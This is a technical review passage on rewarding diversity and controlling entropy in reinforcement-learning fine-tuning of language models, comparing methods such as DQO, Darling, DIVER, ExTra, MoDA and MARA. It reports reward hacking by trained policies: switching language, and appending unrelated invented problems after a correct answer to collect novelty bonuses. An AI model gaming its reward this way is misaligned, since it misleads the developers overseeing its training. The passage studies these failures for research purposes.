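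DQO adds α times the logarithm of the determinant to the reward. Two identical answers would make the determinant zero and its logarithm minus infinity, which would break training. To prevent this, the software adds 1 to each diagonal entry of the matrix, which also weakens the incentive for diversity. When Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues added only 0.1, the share of distinct four-word sequences in answers to general instructions rose from 0.69 to 0.96, but the average score from the reward model fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

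Other measures don't need a distance. A classifier can detect whether two answers mean the same thing. Another measure is prediction error, which researchers first used to make agents explore when rewards were scarce. A separate network learns to predict what the policy will encounter, and the policy earns a reward where the predictions are poor. The reward fades as the network learns. Curiosity-driven RLHF (CD-RLHF) applies this idea to language models. One weakness is that random text never becomes predictable, so it keeps earning a reward. The remaining option is to reward surprise directly, using the probability a model assigns to each output.

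### What an answer is compared with

Most methods compare an answer with the others in its group, because GRPO has already sampled them. But groups are small, and the reward can favour a rare answer only if the group contains one.

Storing earlier answers makes a novelty reward harder to earn, because an answer stops counting as new once the policy has produced it. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) keeps the embeddings of up to six recent correct answers to each question and compares each new answer with these and with the rest of its group. A policy could still cycle through a small set of solutions, because each would count as new again after dropping out of this short memory.

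An output's surprise under a frozen reference model stays the same throughout training. Under the current policy, an output can become unlikely merely because training has drifted away from it. But with a frozen reference, an answer that was once rare keeps earning the novelty bonus even after it becomes the policy's standard reply, so the bonus rewards departure from the original model rather than variety.

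### Rewards for unlikely answers

A bonus for surprise under the reference model works directly against the KL penalty. If the bonus pays α for each nat of surprise and the penalty has strength β, the target distribution becomes

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 − α/β) × exp( R(y)/β )

In the earlier example with three outputs, A and B were equally good, but A was 60 times as likely as B. If α equals β, the reference probabilities have no effect, so A and B become equally likely. If α is larger than β, B becomes more likely than A only because it was originally less likely.

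As with an entropy bonus, worthless strings benefit too. Paying the bonus only for answers that pass a check removes the strings that fail, but a check of the final result still passes a correct solution followed by twenty random words. There are far more texts of that kind than clean solutions, so the target would consist mostly of correct answers with rubbish attached. (Using the current policy's own probabilities instead turns the bonus into an entropy bonus.)

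He, Fried and Welleck (2025) proposed a milder version for finding varied proofs, often called GRPO-Unlikeliness. It reweights the rewards within a group so that less probable answers receive more. Results elsewhere have been mixed. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues found that the method nearly matched DQO on general instructions, with an average reward of 5.86 against 5.92. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it raised the share of distinct four-word sequences from 0.32 under GRPO to 0.86, but pass@10, the share of problems solved within ten attempts, fell from 87.9% to 80.4%.

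### Darling

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, introduced a method from Meta called Darling, which compares answers by meaning. They trained a classifier on human annotations to decide whether two answers are equivalent. In a group of n answers, the diversity of one answer is the share of the others that differ from it in meaning:

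diversity = (number of other answers with a different meaning) / (n − 1)

The training reward is then

reward = quality × diversity

Their illustration uses four short jokes about programming. Two play on the double meaning of "bug", and the other two each have an idea of their own, so the four jokes fall into three groups of meaning. Each bug joke differs from two of the three others and has a diversity of 2/3. The other two jokes have a diversity of 1. Adding invented quality scores shows the effect on training:

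| Joke | Quality | Diversity | Product | Advantage from quality alone | Advantage under Darling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug joke | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.60 | +0.225 | +0.067 |
| Another bug joke | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.53 | +0.125 | 0.000 |
| Good joke, different idea | 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.70 | +0.025 | +0.167 |
| Weak joke, different idea | 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.30 | −0.375 | −0.233 |

The advantages are rewards minus the group mean, because Darling does not divide by the standard deviation. The good joke with a different idea now gets the most reinforcement instead of almost none, while training still discourages the weak joke. Multiplication favours diversity only if the quality scores are positive. If two answers both score −2, the more common one gets the higher reward.

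Darling changes the mix of answers that training converges to. Suppose its classifier labels answers A and B as different in meaning. Each answer's expected reward is its quality times the chance that another sampled answer differs from it, which is 1 minus its own probability. If the two are equal in quality, the less common answer has the higher expected reward, so without a KL penalty training moves towards an even split. If A's quality were 1 and B's were 0.9, the balance would be about 53% to 47%. With quality alone as the reward and a KL penalty of β = 0.001, the same difference would practically eliminate B. However, Darling's reward can raise B's probability only if the policy samples B.

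Li, Zhang and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 prompts from real users, with eight answers per prompt and a reward model to score quality. They measured variety by counting distinct meanings with NoveltyBench. To measure quality, they used GPT-4o to judge answers in AlpacaEval 2.0, which corrects its win rate for length, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge creative writing.

| Model and training | Distinct answers | Length-controlled win rate | Creative writing rating |
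|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 5.28 | 31.9% | 636 |
| GRPO | 2.08 | 48.7% | 659 |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 3.53 | 45.6% | 724 |
| Darling | 5.49 | 55.2% | 905 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, original | 2.95 | 44.6% | 737 |
| GRPO | 2.31 | 73.3% | 1261 |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 3.15 | 69.5% | 1346 |
| Darling | 4.26 | 80.4% | 1531 |

GRPO reduced the 8B model's number of distinct answers by more than half. Darling preserved the number and also produced better answers according to the judges. The 70B model began with less variety, and Darling raised its number of distinct answers well above the original. When a user asked for a single shop that sells leather wallets, with no thought process, the original 70B model named Amazon four times out of four. The Darling version named Fossil once, Coach once and Bellroy twice, but each time it also gave several lines of reasons, which the user had asked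 it not to do.

The comparison with GRPO overstates the effect of the diversity term, because the GRPO baseline divides by the standard deviation and Darling does not. With a noisy reward model, that division turns tiny differences between similar answers into large advantages. Removing it from GRPO raised the 8B model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6%, more than half of the way to Darling's 55.2%. The number of distinct answers rose only from 2.08 to 2.28, so the recovery of variety comes from the diversity term. The division also reduces the variety Darling achieves, since Darling with the division reached only 3.35 distinct answers.

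The choice between multiplying and adding made less difference. When Li, Zhang and colleagues rescaled quality and diversity and added them, the 8B model had a win rate of 53.2% and 5.23 distinct answers. On a separate set of creative writing prompts, adding scored 69.2% and multiplying 68.8%, well within the margin of error. On difficult non-creative prompts, adding scored 32.7% and multiplying 31.1%, both slightly below GRPO's 33.9%, though the margins of error overlap here too. Multiplying does save the developer from choosing a weight for each term.

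Multiplication has another advantage when rewards are 0 and 1, because a wrong answer then receives zero however unusual it is. For mathematics, Darling used a separate classifier, trained on a language model's judgements, to determine whether two solutions were equivalent. Averaged over four sets of competition problems, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 26.9% at pass@1 when trained with Darling and 23.4% with GRPO. At pass@128, the scores were 61.0% and 53.4%. The 14-billion-parameter model gained 1.9 points at pass@1 and 10.2 points at pass@128.

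### Variety that is no use to anyone

Replacing the classifier with a count of four-word sequences lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's pass@1 in mathematics to 22.5%, below that of ordinary GRPO. Li, Zhang and colleagues read the model's answers and found that it often switched to another language or commented on how difficult the problem was. Both behaviours produce word sequences that no other answer contains, without helping to solve the problem.

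Measuring diversity by meaning does not prevent this kind of reward hacking. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues first applied DQO to school mathematics problems, with a reward for the correct final answer and a bonus for diversity between embeddings. The policy learned to solve the problem and then write about something else. Given a question about gold and silver coins, it correctly answered 110 and then wrote an unrelated multiple-choice question about the last digit of a sum of powers of 5. The answer had already passed the check, so the extra text could only increase the reward.

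They tried to fix this by multiplying the diversity term by the similarity between the question and answer embeddings, so that irrelevant text would get a lower reward. After correctly calculating that Bobby's lunches and breaks came to 5 hours, the policy made up and solved a new problem about walking Bobby's dog. The added text was just as useless as before, although it was on topic in that it mentioned Bobby.

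Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues report that the padding did not occur when they replaced the check with a reward model that scored the whole response. DQO then reached a pass@10 of 91.2%, against 87.9% for GRPO, with pass@1 almost unchanged (76.3% against 76.8%). They consider a reward for the final result alone inherently open to this kind of hacking. However, using a reward model brings back the errors of such models in a domain where an exact check exists.

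### Paying for novelty only in correct answers

Another problem is that on a hard question a policy can earn a diversity bonus much more easily than it can find a correct answer, because there are many more ways to be wrong than right. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with their method, DIVER, in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*. Its diversity score uses either the overlap in wording between answers or the share of an answer's formulas that appear in no other answer in the group. An answer with five formulas, two of them unique, gets 0.4 on the formula measure.

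Rewarding diversity in all answers, or only in wrong ones, made responses much longer and greatly reduced accuracy on the test problems. A length penalty prevented most of the increase in length, but accuracy remained poor. Rewarding diversity only in correct answers avoided both problems.

GRPO's normalisation probably made the failure worse. DIVER gives the bonus a weight of only 0.1, but if every answer in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only in the bonus. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancels the 0.1 and scales the bonus up to full strength. On problems that the policy cannot solve, the whole update would train it for diversity.

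With the restriction to correct answers, the reward becomes

reward = correct × (1 + λ × diversity)

where "correct" is 1 or 0, λ starts at 0.1 and shrinks during training, and the software caps diversity at 0.65. A correct answer therefore earns between 1 and 1.065. A policy that is always right but never varied earns about as much as one that is right 94% of the time with the largest possible bonus, so the temptation to trade accuracy for variety is small.

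Hu, Zhang and colleagues also describe the bonus as potential-based shaping and claim that it leaves the best policy unchanged. The argument doesn't hold, because DIVER uses the answer's own diversity score as the final potential. That score differs between answers, so the extra rewards don't cancel. Instead, the correctness condition and the bonus's small weight protect the best policy.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with DIVER averaged 43.1% on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 40.7% for GRPO with looser clipping and no bonus. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, the models were also tested with 1,024 samples per problem. The original model solved 24 problems (80.0%) and the GRPO version 23 (76.7%), so ordinary training had lost solutions that the original could find. The DIVER version solved 26 (86.7%).

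A separate experiment suggests that variety helps even when the policy is not rewarded for it. Hu, Zhang and colleagues sampled twice as many answers as they needed, then trained one model on the most diverse half and another on the least diverse half. The model trained on the more diverse half scored 1.8 points higher on mathematics and 2.6 points higher on other subjects.

ExTra pays for novelty only in correct answers too, but it adds the bonus after GRPO has normalised the rewards:

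advantage = GRPO advantage + γ × novelty, if the answer is correct

Novelty here is 1 minus an answer's highest similarity to any other answer in the group or the memory. Two near-identical answers therefore both score close to zero, even if they are far from the rest, whereas averaging similarity over all the answers could give them high scores.

The order of these operations matters on easy questions. Suppose all six answers in a group are correct, five have a novelty of 0.1 and one has 0.4. Adding the bonus before normalisation gives the five an advantage of −0.45 each and the other +2.24, so training discourages five correct answers. Adding it afterwards with γ = 1 gives advantages of +0.1 and +0.4, so training encourages all six.

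Hu, Jia and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. Averaged over six sets of mathematics problems, the novelty bonus alone raised pass@1 from 47.1% to 51.1% and pass@16 from 66.4% to 70.6%. Their full method scored 52.0% and 73.2%. Raising γ from 1 to 5 lowered the full method's scores to 41.6% and 60.9%, well below plain GRPO. The method still rewarded only correct answers, so that restriction does not make a large bonus safe.

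They also compared measures of novelty within the full method:

| Novelty measure | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise under the policy | 49.4% | 67.9% |
| Four-word sequences | 51.0% | 68.2% |
| Embeddings | 52.0% | 73.2% |

The differences are small for a single attempt and larger for sixteen, as one would expect if novel wording often repeats the same solution. Embeddings were also much slower. They added about 200 seconds to each training step, against about 37 seconds for word sequences. (DQO's extra cost was at most a second or two per step in its own, smaller set-up, without a memory.)

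A bonus for correct answers has no effect when a group contains none, which is when a policy most needs help finding unusual solutions. ExTra has a second mechanism for these questions. It cuts the failed solutions into partial ones, picks one with low average token entropy, meaning that the policy wrote it with little uncertainty, and later has the policy continue from there. In a test on 600 partial solutions to 22 difficult problems, with 16 continuations sampled from each, low entropy correlated with success, but only weakly (−0.23).

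This mechanism works well only with the novelty bonus. By itself, it raised pass@1 by 0.9 points over GRPO but lowered pass@16 by 1.2, presumably because it returned to similar starting points. Combined with the bonus, it gave the best results on both measures. The gains on a second model, Nemotron-1.5B, were smaller, at 1.0 point for pass@1 and 2.6 for pass@16.

### Novelty without a checker

Poems, research ideas and pictures have no answer key, so a developer has to set a quality bar with a reward model. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) does this in a method called MoDA. For each prompt, a reward model scores five answers from the frozen original model, and the bar is

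threshold = lowest score + α × (highest score − average score)

If the five scores run from 2 to 6 with an average of 4, and α is 0.5, the threshold is 3. An answer that scores 3 or more gets a reward for its distance from the nearest other answer in the group. An answer that scores below 3 gets no distance reward, but it still gets a signal about its quality. A fixed threshold for all prompts would be too easy to meet on some and impossible to reach on others.

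MoDA also ties variety to role instructions. During training, the software gives the policy the same prompt six times, each time with a different instruction such as "You are role 3", and rewards each role for differing from the other five. The role numbers have no meaning at the start, but the reward causes the roles to specialise. A user who wants ideas can ask several roles, while a user who wants a fact, such as Albert Einstein's birthday, can leave the role out and get the model's standard behaviour. Rewards such as Darling's build variety into every answer, even when users don't want it.

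The trained model named 40 different shades of blue in 100 answers, compared with about 18 for the original Qwen3-8B. On open-ended prompts not used in training, it scored 0.482 for differences in meaning, while the strongest version of Diverse Preference Optimization, which trains on pairs of answers, scored 0.274. Its average accuracy on seven general tests was also higher than the original model's, by either 10.3% or 10.3 percentage points (the paper reports both).

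*Forty Shades of Blue* adds penalties for excessive length, answering in the wrong language, and faulty formatting or mentioning the role number. These correspond closely to tricks that policies had used elsewhere. The penalties can only cover tricks that somebody has thought of, and a short text about Bobby's dog would incur none of them.

A quality bar is also weakest among the unusual answers that a novelty reward favours. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are good and ordinary, 1% are good and original, and 9% are broken in unusual ways. A reward model that passes every good answer and only 5% of the broken ones looks accurate. But the broken answers that pass are 0.45% of the total and the original ones are 1%, so nearly a third of the unusual answers that receive the novelty bonus are broken. Training then makes both the original and the broken answers more common.

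The reward model can also give low scores to the unusual outputs the developer wants. If it scores a strange but excellent poem below the threshold, the poem gets no novelty reward. Lowering the threshold would allow the poem to be rewarded, but also more of the broken answers.

Evidence about quality is weaker in open-ended tasks than in mathematics. Darling's win rates come from language-model judges, which may favour the same kinds of answers as the reward model used in training. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues asked people to compare answers from DQO with answers from a model trained on quality alone. People rated DQO's answers at least as varied on all 18 prompts, but they did not compare the answers' quality.

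## Controlling randomness during training

No reward, including a novelty reward, can reinforce an output that the policy never samples. Suppose a question comes up ten times during training, with 16 samples each time. An answer with a probability of 1 in 100 has an 80% chance of appearing at least once. At 1 in 1,000 the chance is 15%, and at 1 in 10,000 it is 1.6%.

Training tends to make rare answers even less likely, because reinforcing early successes takes probability away from everything else. Entropy collapse is a rapid fall in the policy's entropy, usually early in training. The opposite failure, entropy explosion, is an uncontrolled rise in entropy that can end with the policy choosing tokens almost at random.

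### Why entropy falls

An update also affects tokens that the policy didn't sample, because the probabilities at each position must sum to 1. Suppose the policy gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, for an entropy of 0.33 nats. If an update moves the split to 0.95 and 0.05, entropy falls to 0.20. If it moves the split to 0.85 and 0.15, entropy rises to 0.42. The direction depends on which token the policy sampled and whether the answer was right:

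| | Common token | Rare token |
|---|---|---|
| In a right answer | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| In a wrong answer | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives these four cases from a formula for the entropy change at each token. In this approximation, a token counts as common if its surprise is below the entropy, which is the average surprise at that position.

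The cases do not balance, because the policy samples common tokens more often and, on questions it can already solve fairly well, the common choice is usually right. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, express this as a covariance:

change in entropy ≈ −η Cov( log π(a), π(a) A(a) )

Here η is the learning rate, a is a possible choice, π(a) is its probability and A(a) is its advantage. The covariance is positive when likely choices tend to have high advantages. In the paper's run with Qwen2.5-7B, the covariance stayed positive throughout training, so entropy kept falling. It was larger on easy questions than on hard ones, where the policy's most likely choices are less often right.

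A collapsed policy also learns slowly, because its nearly identical answers tend to be all correct or all wrong, which gives GRPO no learning signal. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) adds that, without entropy control, the policy's entropy limits the size of its gradient.

### The fitted relation between accuracy and entropy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. One curve fitted all the runs:

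R = −a exp(H) + b

R is accuracy on test problems, H is the average entropy per token, and a and b are positive constants fitted to each model and its training data. Entropy cannot fall below zero, so the highest accuracy on the curve is b − a.

With invented constants a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, accuracy is 26% at an entropy of 1 nat, 47% at 0.5 and 58% at 0.1. The ceiling is 60%, so a policy at 0.1 nats can gain only 2 more points from further training. Cui and colleagues could estimate the ceiling early for the Qwen2.5 models by fitting the curve to the first 36 training steps. The fitted curve predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Three training algorithms gave the same curve for a given model.

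They describe the policy as trading entropy for accuracy. The fit alone can't establish a trade, because entropy and accuracy both change as training proceeds. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested the idea by using an adjustable entropy bonus to hold Qwen2.5-Math-7B near the entropy it had before training. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 contest kept rising and passed that of the run without a bonus, whereas under the fitted curve it would have stayed near its starting point.

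The ceiling therefore applies to ordinary training without entropy control, not to the model itself. Cui and colleagues also say the relation may not be universal, because other researchers saw different patterns with other models or with samples from other policies.

### An entropy bonus in the loss

The oldest remedy adds entropy to the objective:

J = J_reward + α × (average entropy over the tokens of an answer)

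The extra term moves probability from common tokens to rarer ones at every position, whether or not the answer was right. This should keep alternatives likely enough for the policy to sample them, but α is hard to choose. In tests by Cui and colleagues, values of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A value of 0.005 kept entropy steady but gave no better accuracy than the other runs. Also in their tests, a KL penalty stabilised entropy but lowered accuracy.

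Even an entropy coefficient (α) of 0.005 is not reliably safe. In *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with this value, and entropy exploded by step 40. On a question from AIME 2024, the first-token probabilities had become nearly uniform across the vocabulary, and the answer was a mostly meaningless string of tokens. With α = 0.001, entropy did not explode, but the bonus did little to stop its decline.

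Jiang and colleagues attribute the problem to the size of the vocabulary and the length of the answers. If two sensible tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, making them equally likely would add 0.37 nats of entropy. Taking a tenth of each one's probability and spreading it evenly over 150,000 meaningless tokens would add about 1.5 nats. The easiest way to increase the entropy bonus is therefore to produce meaningless tokens. Even a small probability of such tokens is enough to damage long answers. If each token has a 1% chance of being meaningless, only about 1 in 23,000 answers of 1,000 tokens contains none. Jiang and colleagues suggest that errors also spread, because a strange token leaves the policy less certain about the next one, which raises entropy further.

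An adjustable entropy bonus reduces the danger. Jin and colleagues used a version proposed by He, Liu and colleagues (2025), which applies only when entropy is below a target. Its coefficient increases with each training step below the target and decreases with each step above it.

### Asymmetric clipping

PPO and GRPO stop reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set proportion, usually 20%. This rule barely affects a token with a probability of 0.9, which can't rise by 20% anyway. A token at 0.01 loses its learning signal at 0.012. Clip-Higher, part of the DAPO method, raises the upper limit and leaves the lower one unchanged:

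0.8 ≤ new probability / old probability ≤ 1.28

The rare token can now rise to 0.0128 before clipping applies. The difference is small for one batch but adds up over many. Hao and colleagues confirmed that clipping falls mainly on low-probability tokens, so the higher limit restores updates that raise entropy. Loosening the lower limit has the opposite effect, because rare tokens in wrong answers can then lose more probability. (Jin and colleagues found the same in both directions.)

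Clip-Higher prevents entropy collapse but does not control how far entropy rises. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used it to train Qwen3-8B-Base and found that entropy surged between steps 10 and 80. After step 100, entropy was still high and unstable, but accuracy had stopped improving. Raising the upper clipping limit from 1.20 to 1.26 increased the AIME 2024 score from 32.3% to 40.6%, but no setting removed the plateau in accuracy.

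The tokens the policy chose under high uncertainty also changed. Early in training they included "wait" and "perhaps", which often introduce a second thought. By step 80 they were mostly formulaic words such as "so" and "let". The policy seemed to be exploring less even though entropy was high.

### Reweighting right and wrong answers

Common tokens in correct answers lower entropy the most, so another remedy is to give correct answers less weight in the loss. Jin and colleagues multiply the loss of every token with a positive advantage by λ, which starts at 0. In the version that performed best, λ rises by 0.05 after each step where entropy is above a target of 0.2 and falls by 0.05 after each step where it is below, staying between 0 and 1. This kept entropy close to the target. Training only on tokens with zero or positive advantages caused the most severe entropy collapse of any method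 they tried, while training only on tokens with zero or negative advantages kept entropy high.

Wu and colleagues also trace entropy explosion to negative advantages. Most of the early surge in entropy in their Clip-Higher run came from answers that scored below the group mean. When an update lowers the probability of the tokens in a wrong answer, that probability goes to tokens the policy didn't choose, which may be no better.

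Their method, Quantile Advantage Estimation, replaces the group mean in the advantage formula with a quantile of the rewards. For rewards of 0 and 1, this amounts to a switch:

baseline = 0 if the share of right answers is at most 1 − K, and 1 otherwise

With K = 0.4, the switch is at a 60% success rate. If 4 of 16 answers are right, GRPO gives each right answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, whereas the quantile method gives +2.31 and 0. If 12 of 16 are right, GRPO gives +0.58 and −1.73, and the quantile method gives 0 and −2.31. The quantile method therefore reinforces only the rare successes on hard questions and penalises only the remaining failures on easy ones. Overall, it gives about 80% of answers an advantage of zero.

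Wu and colleagues prove that, of all baselines between 0 and 1, this one gives the smallest rise in entropy on hard questions and the smallest fall on easy ones. The proof covers a single small update and treats a whole answer as one choice. In experiments with Qwen3 models on three mathematics contests, the method raised pass@1 and left pass@16 about the same. It therefore made the first attempt more reliable without clearly widening the range of problems the policy could solve.

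### Acting on selected tokens

A few tokens account for much of the fall in entropy. Cui and colleagues gave each token a covariance score, the product of how far its log-probability and its advantage were above their averages. The mean score was 0.003, but for the top 0.02% of tokens it was 5.65. Their Clip-Cov method leaves a random 0.02% of tokens out of the update, all with very high scores. KL-Cov keeps the highest-scoring tokens in but penalises changes in their probabilities. These are the average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks:

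| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| Clip-Higher | 38.8% | 47.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

SIREN, the method of Jiang and colleagues, keeps the entropy bonus but restricts it in three ways. It calculates entropy only over the most likely tokens at each position, the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, so moving probability to meaningless tokens outside the set earns nothing. It counts only the positions in each answer with the highest entropy, which are often words such as "then" that set the direction of the reasoning. Finally, it replaces the bonus with a penalty for distance from the starting value:

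penalty = (entropy − initial entropy)²

Training now penalises entropy that is too high as much as entropy that is too low. This was the most important of the three changes. Without it, entropy rose far too high even at a coefficient of 0.0001, and the average score for a single answer fell from 46.1% to 30.6%.

Jiang and colleagues tested SIREN on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five benchmarks, mainly by majority vote, which takes the most frequent of several sampled answers. SIREN averaged 54.6%, compared with 49.2% for a plain bonus and 49.8% for the best of the other methods. Its lead was smaller for single answers, at 46.1% to 44.5%. In majority voting on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, SIREN led by about 6.6 points, or two of the 30 problems in each contest.

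Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PAEC*, select positions more gradually. Each position gets a weight based on its entropy and on how close the two most likely tokens are. For the second part, the score is

2 p₂ / (p₁ + p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of those two tokens. It is 1 for an even split and 0.2 for a split of 0.9 and 0.1. The method adds a small bonus for entropy at the weighted positions, and a penalty that applies only when their average entropy drops below a floor. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the majority-vote average over five benchmarks was 41.6%, against 35.5% for GRPO and 38.7% for a bonus that adjusts to the difficulty of the question. For single answers, the lead over that adjustable bonus was only 0.3 points. Removing either the floor or the weights cost about 3 points in majority voting.

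### Collapse and overconfidence

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Jin and colleagues tested one aspect of calibration, whether right answers get higher probabilities than wrong ones, by measuring the average log-probability per token. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave right answers higher values. Training with GRPO raised the probabilities of both right and wrong answers and narrowed the gap between them. The model became more accurate, but its confidence became a poorer guide to which answers were right.

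Jin and colleagues then varied the entropy coefficient. A negative value, which rewards low entropy, made both the overconfidence and the collapse worse. A value of 0.001 reduced both, and 0.002 reduced them further. Because they changed the coefficient deliberately, this is better evidence than a correlation. However, the coefficient could affect confidence and entropy separately, and they claim only a potential link.

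The narrower gap matters when no checker is available, because picking the sample with the highest average log-probability, as in the Codex test, works only if right answers tend to be more probable than wrong ones.

### Disputed explanations

Jin and colleagues also compared most of these remedies in one set-up. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 problems and sampled 64 answers to each test problem in five mathematics benchmarks. All the runs below made four updates per batch of samples, except where noted:

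| Training | Entropy | Average accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Adjustable bonus, target 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4% | 73.8% |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
| Looser lower limit | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| Reweighting, target 0.2 | 0.187 | 45.7% | 73.2% |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0% | 75.8% |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5% | 74.4% |
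| Random clipping | 0.058 | 44.9% | 73.1% |
| Entropy added to advantage | 0.017 | 45.5% | 71.0% |

Entropy varies more than thirtyfold in this table, but average accuracy stays within about 2 points. The remedies seem to help more when the model gets repeated attempts, since the runs with the lowest entropy have the lowest pass@64. A developer could get much of that benefit without a new method by making one update per batch instead of four, though this lowers average accuracy by almost a point.

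The gains that Cui and colleagues reported for Clip-Cov and KL-Cov do not appear in average accuracy here. Jiang and colleagues, who also used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, found little or no gain in single-answer accuracy either. Both groups started from a different model than Cui and colleagues, so these are not exact replications. The result for random clipping is harder to reconcile with the theory behind Clip-Cov. Random clipping drops a few tokens with positive advantages at random, without calculating covariance, yet it matched Clip-Cov's average accuracy. Clip-Cov did better at pass@64.

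Hao and colleagues dispute the covariance estimate. They tested it on three Qwen models, where the correlation between predicted and measured changes in entropy was between 0 and 0.05. Their own formula reached about 0.4, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained. Cui and colleagues had reported a close match for the covariance estimate, but they compared curves averaged over whole batches and treated each answer as a single choice. The covariance may therefore describe the overall trend correctly but be useless for predicting individual changes.

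The sharpest disagreement is about adding entropy to the advantage. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) proposed this after finding that words that connect steps of reasoning, such as "because" and "however", tend to have high entropy. The method gives high-entropy tokens a larger advantage, on the theory that this encourages exploration. It strengthens the updates to uncertain tokens in right answers and weakens those in wrong answers, without reversing either, whereas an entropy bonus in the loss pushes entropy up directly. Hao and colleagues found that once entropy had begun to fall, the method made it fall faster than plain GRPO did. Jin and colleagues also saw it deepen the collapse in entropy, yet it had the second-highest average accuracy in their comparison, so it may work for some reason other than encouraging exploration.

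Researchers also disagree about whether there is a best level of entropy. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) reports that performance peaks at an intermediate level. Cui and colleagues saw no relation between performance and the entropy levels they set. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) concludes from its theory that changes in entropy are not directly tied to performance. Jin and colleagues found that the correlation between entropy and average accuracy within a training run ranged from −0.89 on a programming benchmark to +0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark.

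One likely reason for the conflicting results is that average token entropy measures uncertainty about the next word, regardless of whether the choice affects the reasoning. A policy that splits its probability between "so" and "therefore" can have the same entropy as one that splits it between two methods of proof, but only the second is likely to find a new solution.

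## Objectives that share probability among all good outputs

Entropy bonuses and clipping rules control how random the policy is, but not which outputs share the probability. A more direct approach is to choose a target distribution over whole outputs, then find a reward or loss that trains the policy to match it. The target gives every good output a reasonable share of the probability, instead of favouring only the best one.

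In the example with outputs A, B and C, A and B were equally good, but the reference model produced A 60 times as often as B. With equal rewards, a KL penalty preserved that ratio at every strength β. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to even out such ratios by changing the reward, the loss or the reference model.

### Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation

GX-Chen and colleagues built Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA) on the condition for two outputs to be equally likely in the target distribution: the rarer one's extra reward must equal β times the difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model. MARA sets the rewards of all good outputs so that this holds. For each batch, the software does the following:

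1. It samples answers from the policy and scores them.
2. It counts an answer as good if its reward is at least a threshold τ. This can be a fixed number or, if the range of rewards is unknown, an upper percentile of the scores in the batch.
3. Among the good answers, it picks the one with the highest probability under the reference model. This answer, z, is the anchor.
4. It replaces the reward of each good answer y with R(z) + β( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) ).
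5. It leaves the other rewards alone and runs an ordinary update.

In the example, A is the anchor and keeps its reward of 1. At β = 0.1, B's reward becomes 1 + 0.1 × log 60, or about 1.41, while C's reward stays at 0. The target is now almost exactly half A and half B, with about 0.0015% left for C. At β = 0.5, B's reward is 3.05, and the target is 48% A, 48% B and 4% C.

The split is even because the reference probability cancels. The target multiplies π_ref(y) by exp(reward/β), and for a good answer this gives

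π_ref(y) × exp(R(z)/β) × π_ref(z) / π_ref(y) = π_ref(z) exp(R(z)/β)

which is the same for every good answer. MARA is therefore a bonus for surprise under the reference model, set to cancel the KL penalty exactly and paid only above the threshold. It needs no classifier or embeddings to measure diversity.

The cancellation applies to reverse KL. With a forward KL penalty at β = 0.1, the same rewards would give B about 83% of the target and A 15%. GX-Chen and colleagues also outline a variant that changes both the reference probabilities and the rewards. This variant is equivalent to the original under reverse KL.

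An even split is much further from the reference model than the ordinary target. Its KL divergence is 1.86 nats, compared with 0.49 for a policy that only filters out C. MARA also ignores quality differences above the threshold, so with τ = 0.8 an answer that scores 0.81 gets the same probability as one that scores 0.99.

A larger problem for text is that the target distribution spreads probability evenly over exact outputs rather than ideas. If one joke has 1,000 acceptable wordings and another has ten, the first joke gets 99% of the probability. Longer answers also tend to get larger bonuses because they are less probable. At β = 0.1, an answer 100 nats less likely than the anchor gets 10 extra points.

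### MARA on numbers, chat and molecules

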